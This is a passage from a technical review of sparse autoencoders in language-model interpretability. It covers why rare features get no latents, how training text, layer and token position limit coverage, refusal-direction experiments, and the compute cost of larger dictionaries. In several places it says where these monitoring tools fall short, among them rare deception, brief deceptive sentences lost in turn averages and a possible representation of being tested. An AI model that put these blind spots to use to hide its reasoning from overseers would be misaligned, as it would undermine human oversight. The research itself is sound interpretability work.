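The preference for common concepts follows from the SAE's loss, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show with a simple model. Suppose that every feature is a single direction, perpendicular to all the others, and has strength 1 whenever it is present. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the squared error is 1 on each token where the feature appears. If it has one, the error is zero and the sparsity penalty is λ. For a feature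 present on a share p of tokens, a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

p × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.1, a latent reduces the average loss by 0.009 if its feature appears on one token in a hundred, but by only 0.00000009 if the feature appears on one token in ten million. An SAE with N latents therefore minimizes its loss by using them for the N most frequent features, even if that means representing a common punctuation mark instead of a rare sign of deception.

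This may also explain the threshold. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow the same pattern, and N living latents represented the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would be about 1/N as frequent as the most common. Templeton and colleagues speculate about this connection to Zipf's law.

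The model treats all features as perpendicular, but some real features are not. It also assumes that each latent belongs to a single feature, which is false when absorption occurs. Finally, it describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach.

### Rare features when there are enough latents

Korznikov and colleagues ran a second version of their artificial-data test, in which the SAEs had one latent for each of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. In this version, feature frequency ranged from about 6 percent of samples for the most common feature to about one sample in 300,000 for the rarest. Each sample contained an average of 20 features, and the researchers set the SAEs' sparsity to match.

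TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on moderately frequent features, but missed some of the most common ones.

Explained variance could hardly have revealed the problem. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences in the data, while the rarest half account for less than 1 percent, so an SAE could miss that half with almost no loss in reconstruction.

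There were enough latents for every feature, so a shortage can't explain the result. The spare latents may have reduced the loss more by representing pairs of common features than by representing rare features. Suppose two unrelated features each appear in 5 percent of samples. They appear together in one sample in 400, where a single latent for the pair could replace two active latents and avoid one penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, this reduces the average loss by 0.00025. A latent for a feature that appears once in 100,000 samples reduces it by only 0.000009, so the redundant latent for the pair reduces the loss by almost 30 times as much.

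Rare features are also slow to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that a feature's decoder direction improves only on inputs where its latent is active. Averaged over the data, the gradient is proportional to the feature's frequency, so with plain gradient descent, a feature a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to learn. Adam, the optimizer used to train many SAEs, rescales the updates, which in their analysis narrows the gap in learning time between common and rare features but doesn't close it.

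When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, so the drop to 43 percent is good evidence that rarity hurts recovery. But rarity does not explain every failure, because the other three designs failed even with equally common features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that these designs' looser control of sparsity left more room for solutions that reconstruct well from the wrong directions.

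The ranking of designs also depends on the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They included correlations, a hierarchy of general and specific features, and frequencies that follow a Zipf-like curve. They gave most SAEs only 4,096 latents, arguing that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true number of features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite their poor reconstruction. No design matched them perfectly, even though every feature was built as a single direction. The rarest features had a base frequency of about one sample in 2,000, so rare features are much easier to recover in this test than in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

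Vafaii and colleagues designed a training method, BeFOND, that rescales each update to compensate for a feature's frequency. It also replaces the encoder's single pass with repeated steps in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation. On a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent per feature, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other designs they tested. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested how well a classifier could recognise a concept from a single latent. Going from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised BeFOND's accuracy from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained about 0.006. These gains are small, and the test doesn't measure how many rare concepts the extra latents covered. The repeated steps also take more computation than a single pass.

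A theoretical result suggests that reweighting for frequency may not be enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified SAE exactly and finds that it generally fails to recover the true features in full unless they are extremely sparse. Sparse features rarely coincide, which makes them easier to separate, but they also appear in fewer training examples. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), for example, an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had.

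### What a larger dictionary adds

If SAEs learn features in order of frequency, a larger dictionary should find the same concepts as a smaller one and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions, that the SAE comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that its sparsity setting suits the data. Under those conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover a growing list of features, starting with the most common.

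The theory gives a reason why a small dictionary would learn real concepts instead of convenient mixtures. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. That word is efficient until the person sees a tree alone and needs a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words work better once the tree and pavement appear apart often enough. No SAE can separate two features that always appear together.

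To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. They also looked at hierarchies such as places and species, where splitting might remove the general concepts. In some cases the general concept faded as the dictionary grew but returned at larger sizes. The general "punctuation" latent that disappears in a mid-sized dictionary might therefore come back in a larger one. It is not yet known whether this holds for the token-by-token activations inside a chat model.

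Coverage grows more slowly than the number of latents. Some of the new latents in Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries, such as those about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, but others only split an existing latent, such as the one for San Francisco. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary with two latents for the word "United". Larger dictionaries also need more varied data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), doubling the number of latents raised explained variance by 2 to 3 percentage points and roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed.

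### What the reconstructions leave out

Even the largest dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. On held-out activations, the maps explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error.

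This suggests that SAEs miss whole groups of directions, since random errors would not be predictable in this way. Larger SAEs also mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues used the term "nonlinear error" for the part that the map could not predict. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part. Suppose an SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained and half of that is nonlinear error. If the trend continued, no dictionary of that design and sparsity, however large, could explain more than 85 percent of the variance. Allowing more active latents per token reduced the nonlinear error but made the representation less sparse.

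The nonlinear error does not seem to consist mainly of rare features that lack a latent. When Engels and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the two parts of the error, the one for the nonlinear part explained 41 percent of its variance, against 46 percent for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Those differences are small. The nonlinear part is also not harmless noise, since leaving it out worsened the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

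A later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), proposed that the neglected directions contain dense features, which are properties present on a large share of tokens. The loss favours frequent features, but a latent is worth activating on a token only if it reduces the squared error there by more than its penalty. A property that is weakly present everywhere might never reduce the error enough on any single token, even if its effect adds up to a lot over a whole text. If Engels is right, SAEs miss some of the most common features as well as the rarest.

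### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts have no single direction for a latent to match. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in a circle and the months in a similar one. The models use these circles to solve problems such as which day comes a given number of days after another.

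*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider set of curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for colours, temperatures and years. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

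An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A few latents can span the space that contains it and all be active together, like the axes of a graph, or each latent can cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs and found an inefficient mixture of the two. They added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left of the shape. The explained share kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the shape occupied. For the shape representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

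A search for "the latent for the year" would therefore fail, even though all the SAEs in this analysis explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the shapes by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Without labels, this recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. They consider the method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

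Curved features could also reduce coverage of other features by using up latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc. Suppose a circle is present on one token in ten, and one more latent lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average reduction across all tokens is 0.0001, more than ten times the reduction from a latent for a new feature that appears on one token in 100,000. In their most extreme simulation, a single common curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

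This may not happen in practice. The points on the toy circle all had the same strength, but real features vary. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. They also looked for tightly packed latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few pairs with almost the same direction. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of a language model's features or the shapes of most of them.

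## How training text, layer and token position limit coverage

How often a concept appears depends on the text, so the choice of training text can determine whether the concept gets its own latent. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 30,000 living latents should cover most concepts that appear at least once in 30,000 tokens. Suppose harmful requests come up once per thousand tokens of chatbot conversation and once per million tokens of web text. A dictionary of that size would probably have a latent for them if it were trained on conversations, but probably not if it were trained on web text, where it would need about a million living latents to get one.

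The same arithmetic applies to code, medicine and minority languages. If a language makes up one token in 10,000 of the SAE's training text, a grammatical feature that occurs on one in ten of those tokens appears only once per 100,000 tokens overall. The language model may still represent the feature well, because it learned from far more text than the SAE did.

### The refusal direction as a test case

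*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) was an early demonstration. It used refusal because researchers can compute the refusal direction without an SAE, by contrasting harmful instructions with harmless ones. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild that direction from a few latents.

Two SAEs were trained on activations from the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, with identical settings. One used text from the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots.

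The web dictionary needed more than 32 latents to match the refusal direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary did. The most important chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. Its counterpart in the web dictionary was active on the markers that separate turns, often after an answer, and had no clear link to refusal. The web latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb".

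This was hard to predict from ordinary quality measures. Kissane and colleagues tested both SAEs on both kinds of text and measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they replaced its activations with the reconstructions.

| SAE trained on | Explained variance, chat | Explained variance, web | Rise in loss, chat | Rise in loss, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
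| Web | 75.4% | 80.8% | 0.50 | 0.28 |

On chat text, the web dictionary's explained variance was only six points lower than the chat dictionary's, although the web dictionary had largely failed to capture refusal. On web text, the chat dictionary damaged the model's predictions more than twice as much as the web dictionary did.

Mixing web text with conversations might avoid much of that drawback. Replacing 4 percent of the web text with conversations would raise the frequency of harmful requests in the example to about once in 24,000 tokens, enough to pass the threshold. Kissane and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bricken and others added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, and the SAE learned more latents on the subject.

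The training text also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model (before chat training) with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with web text. These results all come from one small model and one training run per dataset, and a much larger SAE trained on web text might have found the refusal direction.

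### A dictionary for medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should train a separate dictionary for each domain instead of general ones. They trained SAEs on layer 20 activations of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every level of sparsity, and some of their latents represented concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. They also left less reconstruction error that a linear map could predict, as one would expect if the general dictionaries lacked directions for medical concepts.

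Some of the gain probably comes from the format of the examples. About 183,000 of the 195,000 are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, so the SAEs could also learn features of that format. Doctors' notes would be a harder test.

General-purpose dictionaries sometimes reconstruct medical text as well as other text. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), public general-purpose SAEs explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the activations of MedGemma-4B, a Gemma model adapted to medicine, on both medical and general prompts. But given the refusal experiment, equal reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has latents for rare medical concepts.

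### Raising the frequency of a rare concept

Most rare subjects lack an existing corpus of 50 million tokens. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a way to train specialised SAEs that needs only a small sample of text on the subject. The researcher starts with a general-purpose SAE, uses the sample to search a large corpus for similar documents, and continues training the SAE on those documents.

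Muhamed and colleagues expanded a physics sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens by searching web text for similar material. Searching by meaning, using embeddings, worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on a different kind of physics text. The SAE trained on the expanded sample damaged the model's predictions on physics text less than an SAE given extra training on unselected web text, at the same number of active latents. Its latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers. Training for several passes over the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on other physics text, probably because the SAE began to fit the sample's format.

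Even within physics, training favours the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + ... + e^(tL_N)) / N]

The tilted loss is nearly the ordinary average when t is close to zero and nearly the largest single loss when t is very large. For example, four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average loss of 2. With t = 1, their tilted loss is 3.7, and the example with a loss of 5 has 95 percent of the influence on the next training step instead of 25 percent. Examples of a concept that lacks a latent tend to have high losses, so tilting should help the SAE learn a latent for that concept.

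Tilting made the latents cover more of the rare words in physics, and their descriptions predicted activations better. Without tilting, specialised latents were no easier to describe than the baseline's. But tilting also made latents broader, so they are less suited to controlling one concept precisely.

Muhamed and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted professions from short biographies. It had learned to do so because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers removed the latents that carried the gender signal and measured accuracy on whichever group did worst, such as male nurses. This accuracy rose from 24.4 percent to 76.0 percent with general SAEs and to 88.5 percent with specialised SAEs developed from just five seed biographies. The difference almost disappeared after they retrained the classifier,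 when accuracy was 89.0 percent with the general SAEs and 89.5 percent with the specialised ones.

The specialised SAEs kept their advantage when the general dictionary was too small. With dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, the figures after retraining were 57.1 percent for the general SAEs and 88.5 percent for the specialised ones. Specialising therefore seems most useful when the general dictionary lacks the concept.

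Further training doesn't add latents, so any that come to represent physics were previously either unused or representing something else. The dictionary will probably cover other subjects less well, as happened with the chat dictionary. The result also depends on the sample of text, and researchers can't collect a sample for a concept they haven't thought of.

### Text the model would not write

If text chosen for its subject is also unlike the model's training data, the model's activations may be unusual, and the latents may reflect the dataset more than the model. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) avoids outside text by having the model generate its own, prompted with only the beginning-of-sequence token. The SAE is then trained on the model's activations for about 100 million tokens of this output.

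One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on text generated by the model itself with SAEs trained on web text. It defined a "fake feature" as a latent that is active on more than 10 percent of randomly generated input. The SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer fake features in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, so web text resembled their training data. Classifiers also did better with the SAEs trained on self-generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons.

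The definition of a fake feature is debatable, because a latent that detects gibberish would count as fake even if the model really represents that property. Self-generated text may also be too narrow. The first tokens of the texts that Gemma 2B wrote covered only 0.4 percent of its vocabulary. In four of five models, fewer latents reappeared in a second training run with self-generated text than with either of two web datasets, and Cho and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety may be the reason. More latents reappeared with self-generated text than with any of three collections of instructions and answers, but while the difference was clear for Pythia 2.8B, it was almost zero for Pythia 1.4B on two of the three.

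A model's own output also contains few examples of its rare behaviours. If a model seldom deceives anyone, its ordinary output will contain little deception for an SAE to learn from.

The refusal experiment suggests that it matters more for training text to contain the right concept than to resemble what the model might write. Conversations were presumably less natural for the base Qwen model than for the chat model, yet they gave the better match to the refusal direction.

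### Latents that a search misses

Researchers can miss a concept even when the dictionary covers it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,000 latents for ones that detect whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions, some of which are unanswerable. At layer 31, the best single latents classified about 80 percent of new SQuAD questions correctly.

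Heindrich and colleagues then tested these latents on other questions. Some asked for the result of an equation that might contain an unknown variable, and others asked for the age of a celebrity who might not exist. At layer 31, several latents worked well on the equations but badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. At layer 20, almost all of them failed on the celebrities. Layer 20 did have latents that worked well on the celebrities, the equations and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. On the other datasets, combining several of the SQuAD latents did no better than the best single latent.

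The dictionary may have split one concept into several, or the model may have no single feature for "answerable". Ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, also transferred unevenly, so the SAE is unlikely to be the only cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest that the sparsity rule may be unsuitable or that the encoder may assign the wrong strengths to features. Searching with examples from one dataset can't show which of these causes is responsible.

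A concept can remain partly detectable even when the SAE's training data leaves it out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs from nine classes of a ten-class dataset, leaving out tench, a kind of fish. Combinations of the SAEs' latents could still partly identify photographs of tench. Finding such a combination requires labelled examples, and image embeddings are only a rough guide to language models.

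Researchers can also alter the training text to make latents more robust. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced a random 30 percent of tokens with an ellipsis before running the text through the language model. This was meant to break up words that usually appear together, since such patterns encourage an SAE to merge concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 20 active latents, masking raised the absorption score from 90.8 to 94.6, where 100 means no absorption. With 80 or 160 active latents, absorption was already rare and masking made it slightly worse.

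Masking also improved classifiers on eight datasets unlike their training data, by 2.4 percent for Gemma and 1.5 percent for a small Pythia model. Classifiers that used the raw activations still did better. It isn't obvious why masking should reduce absorption in the spelling test, because "short" starts with S whatever words surround it. The result counts against a strong version of the worry about foreign text, since no model would normally write text with 30 percent of its words missing.

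### One layer at a time

An SAE trained on one layer can find only what the network represents there. The usual remedy is to train a separate SAE for every layer, as Gemma Scope does. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single SAE on activations from several layers, choosing one layer for each token.

Zeng and colleagues select the layer whose activation h contributes most to predicting the next token. They measure this contribution as g · h, where g is the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to h. If h is (2, 1) and g is (0.5, −0.2), the product is 0.8, so replacing h with zeros would lower the log-probability by roughly 0.8.

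They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with nine layers to choose from. The dictionary contained 5,319 interpretable latents by their count, compared with 2,916 for an SAE trained on layer 11 alone. The count is generous because it includes any latent strongly active in at least four contexts. GPT-4o also graded the coherence of 100 latents of each kind, and the difference was smaller, at 4.44 against 4.15 out of 5.

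Reconstruction was worse, with a relative error of 0.24 against 0.13. But when Zeng and colleagues replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the model's prediction loss fell by 0.20. They traced the drop to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that were irrelevant to the next token or interfered with predicting it.

That focus limits discovery. A model may represent something that has no effect on the next word, such as the possibility that it is being tested, and this method could miss the layer that holds it. Also, 87 of 100 latents each drew all their activations from a single layer. A comparison with several single-layer SAEs of the same total size would show more clearly whether choosing a layer for each token improves coverage.

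### Traits that span a passage

Most SAEs reconstruct activations one token at a time, which makes them more likely to miss traits spread across many tokens. Suppose a 200-token answer has a condescending tone, present at strength 0.2 on every token, and one unusual word whose feature has strength 5. Leaving out the tone adds only 0.04 to the squared error on each token, less than a sparsity penalty of 0.1 for including it. Averaging the activations over the whole answer keeps the tone at 0.2 but reduces the word's feature to 0.025.

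Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, apply this idea to conversations. They average the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. In one example, a user asks Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The main latents from a per-token SAE concern digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged SAE has a latent for wrong answers to puzzles about digits. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear.

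The June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* summarises their broader test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge chose the turn-averaged latents over the per-token ones as the more complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. It identified the right turn among ten 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95 percent of the time with per-token latents, which often name particular words in the turn. The 77 percent figure warrants some caution because broad descriptions can sound complete without being accurate.

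The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed single tokens with a relative error of 1.80, worse than the 1 that an output of all zeros would score. Der and colleagues also built a nested SAE, in which half of the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the 0.097 and 0.162 of SAEs trained separately for each. In the hand-picked examples, the nested SAE found many of the high-level traits but missed some.

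Averaging also hides brief events. If a turn of 2,000 tokens contains one deceptive sentence of 20 tokens, the average retains only a hundredth of that sentence's signal. The average also doesn't show where in the turn the sentence was.

Averaging over shorter passages is a compromise. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. They sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and checked whether the texts that activated each latent shared an idea that a surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, couldn't explain. With chunks, 34.8 percent of latents passed, compared with 17.2 percent for a per-token BatchTopK SAE.

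A second test depends less on a judge's preferences. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they abandon a line of thought, so a latent that seems to detect backtracking may only detect that word. After Wang and colleagues removed such cues, the chunk-level SAE still detected 66 percent of backtracking cases, while the per-token SAEs detected fewer than 5 percent.

They also trained a version to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. Neighbouring passages tend to share a subject but not exact wording, so this target favours latents that represent the subject. In a test of matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, this version placed the right passage among its top five matches 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best per-token SAE.

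### What contrastive examples cover

Contrastive vectors have no frequency threshold, because the researcher decides how often the concept appears. In the Qwen experiment, a set of harmful and harmless instructions was enough to find a direction that a dictionary trained on 400 million tokens of web text had largely missed. The researcher also chooses the layer and can average activations over a whole answer. Persona vectors are computed this way, and Der and colleagues got the idea for turn-averaged SAEs from them.

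However, the vector covers only the contrast in the examples, including any accidental differences between the two sets, and it may work less well on new prompts.

A direction extracted from one set of examples may also capture only part of a behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several geometrically distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them increased refusals by a similar amount and made the model refuse harmless requests too. The directions differed mainly in whether the model refused by citing a policy, asking for missing information or deflecting the question. A researcher who extracted one of them and checked only whether the model refused would have no reason to look for the others.

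## What each method costs in data and compute

Extracting a contrastive vector takes seconds of compute and yields one direction, while training an SAE takes at least hours and yields tens of thousands of latents, which are of little use until they are labelled. The full SAE process consists of running the language model over text, storing or streaming the activations, training the SAE on them, and labelling the latents.

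### From text to a trained dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 73,728 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. They also report its running time.

Running a language model takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. Gemma-2-2B has about two billion weights apart from its table of token vectors. The SAE reads layer 12 of 26, so the model can stop there and use only about a billion of those weights. That comes to 2 × 10⁹ operations per token, or 10¹⁸ for the whole run.

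For the training itself, let d be the number of dimensions, m the number of latents and T the number of tokens. The encoder and the decoder have d × m weights each. Every token costs two operations per weight on the way forward and about four on the way back, when the training program works out how to change each weight. Six operations on 2 × d × m weights give

training operations ≈ 12 × d × m × T

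With the numbers above, 12 × 2,304 × 73,728 × 500,000,000 is again about 10¹⁸. (A stricter count has 10 in place of 12, because the backward calculation can stop at the encoder's weights.)

Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours for each SAE on one A100, an Nvidia chip. At its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the chip would finish 10¹⁸ operations in less than an hour. Even if the 12 hours include running Gemma, the chip averaged about 15 percent of its peak. Real runs lose time to moving data and updating weights, and some use slower, more precise arithmetic. The formula is therefore better for comparing runs than for predicting how long one will take.

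Memory also limits the size of a dictionary. Training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, its gradient and two running averages. This SAE's 340 million weights need 5.4 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip. A dictionary of 16 million latents for the same activations would have 77 billion weights and need more than a terabyte, split across many chips.

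Storing the activations avoids rerunning the language model but takes disk space. At two bytes per number, 500 million activations of 2,304 numbers each fill 2.3 terabytes. Activations can also be streamed. The model processes text to fill a buffer with activations, training draws shuffled batches from the buffer, and the model then refills it. Streaming needs almost no disk space, but the language model has to run again for each new batch of SAEs. Researchers seldom train just one SAE, so the total compute grows. Korznikov and colleagues used five sparsity levels for each design, which comes to about 60 hours per design for a single layer.

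The case for storing activations gets stronger as the language model gets larger. Running a model with 27 billion weights halfway takes 2.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Training an SAE with 73,728 latents on 5,376-dimensional activations from such a model takes less than a fifth as many.

### How the bill grows with the dictionary

In April 2024, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published scaling laws for SAEs on a small four-layer transformer. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how a result changes with the resources used. Compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so they looked for the split between the two that gave the lowest loss.

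Templeton and colleagues measured how dictionary training scales with compute on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. They used these curves to decide how long to train their dictionary of 34 million latents. Outsiders can't calculate the price of training from the curves, because Anthropic did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some of the plots.

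The loss is a rather imprecise guide for dividing compute between the number of latents and training time, because two dictionaries with nearly the same loss can describe the activations quite differently. In another note from April 2024, Conerly and colleagues mention cases where they halved the number of latents and trained for twice as long, which uses the same compute. The reconstruction error and the L1 penalty changed by less than 1 percent, but the average number of active latents fell by 30 percent.

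Gao and colleagues question whether SAEs should be trained for the lowest loss per unit of compute at all. That goal makes sense for language models, which people train for their predictions, but people train SAEs for their latents, and a dictionary with more latents reconstructs activations more easily whether or not the latents mean anything. They therefore also trained SAEs until further training hardly helped, and measured how many tokens this took. The number grew as m^0.65 for GPT-4, where m is the number of latents, and as m^0.6 for the much smaller GPT-2. A tenfold larger dictionary for GPT-4 would then need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as many operations.

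Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break, because if text grows more slowly than the dictionary, the text per latent keeps shrinking until a latent would have almost no examples to learn from. They could not train their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, to convergence even with 40 billion tokens. That is about 2,500 tokens per latent, compared with nearly 6,800 for Korznikov and colleagues' SAE. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error with the same number of active latents, so the compute needed also rises with the size of the language model.

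Dead latents increase the compute used per working latent. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, 65 percent of the latents were dead, so each working latent took nearly three times the compute that the formula gives. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a training signal, adds about 10 percent to the computation. With this loss and 7 percent of latents dead, each working latent takes about 1.2 times the formula's figure.

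### What a rarer concept costs

No published scaling law shows how much more data and compute it takes to find a rarer concept, but two earlier results allow an estimate. The frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a concept ten times rarer needs about ten times as many living latents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* found that the number of distinct activations an SAE needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of latents. This is to be expected, since a concept ten times rarer needs ten times as much text to appear equally often. With ten times the latents and ten times the tokens, training takes a hundred times as many operations.

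This is an inference from two rules of thumb, and no experiment has tested it directly. If Gao and colleagues' exponent holds for the tokens, the factor is 45. The consequences are still large. If the example SAE, which took 10¹⁸ operations, just reaches concepts that appear once in 70,000 tokens, a concept that appears once in 7 million tokens would need 10²² operations, or about 14 years on one A100 at the same speed.

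Sparse computation reduces the compute needed. Only a few hundred latents are active on a token, so the decoder and the backward pass can skip the rest. The encoder's forward pass still has to test every latent to find the active ones, and Gao and colleagues found that this step accounts for most of the compute. It takes 2 × d × m operations per token, compared with 12 × d × m without sparse computation, so the saving is at most sixfold. The number of operations still grows with the size of the dictionary, so the hundredfold ratio for the training itself remains. Changing that ratio would require a design that can rule out most of the dictionary without testing each latent.

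Running the language model also lowers the ratio, because the compute it takes depends on the number of tokens and not on the number of latents. In the Gemma example, increasing the latents from 73,728 to 737,280 and the tokens from 500 million to 5 billion raises the combined compute 55-fold with ordinary training and 23-fold with sparse training. At larger sizes, the dictionary accounts for most of the compute and the ratio rises back towards 100.

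All of this assumes that the mix of training text stays the same. Adding text about the concept would avoid both increases.

### What the public suites offer

Most researchers download SAEs that someone else trained instead of training their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows how much data and compute it takes to produce them on a large scale. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, nearly ten thousand times the storage in the Gemma example. The project used over 6 × 10²² operations, which is more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 60,000 times the compute of the run by Korznikov and colleagues.

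Vafaii and colleagues list the number of training tokens for each size of SAE in the collection: 4 billion for 16,000 latents, 8 billion for 32,000 to 524,000 latents, and 16 billion for a million. The number of tokens grew fourfold while the dictionary grew about 64-fold, which is even slower than Gao and colleagues' exponent would suggest. Tokens per latent fell from about 244,000 in the smallest dictionaries to about 15,000 in the largest.

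*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite for Qwen3 models and compares it with the main alternatives.

| Suite | Language models | Activations covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 |
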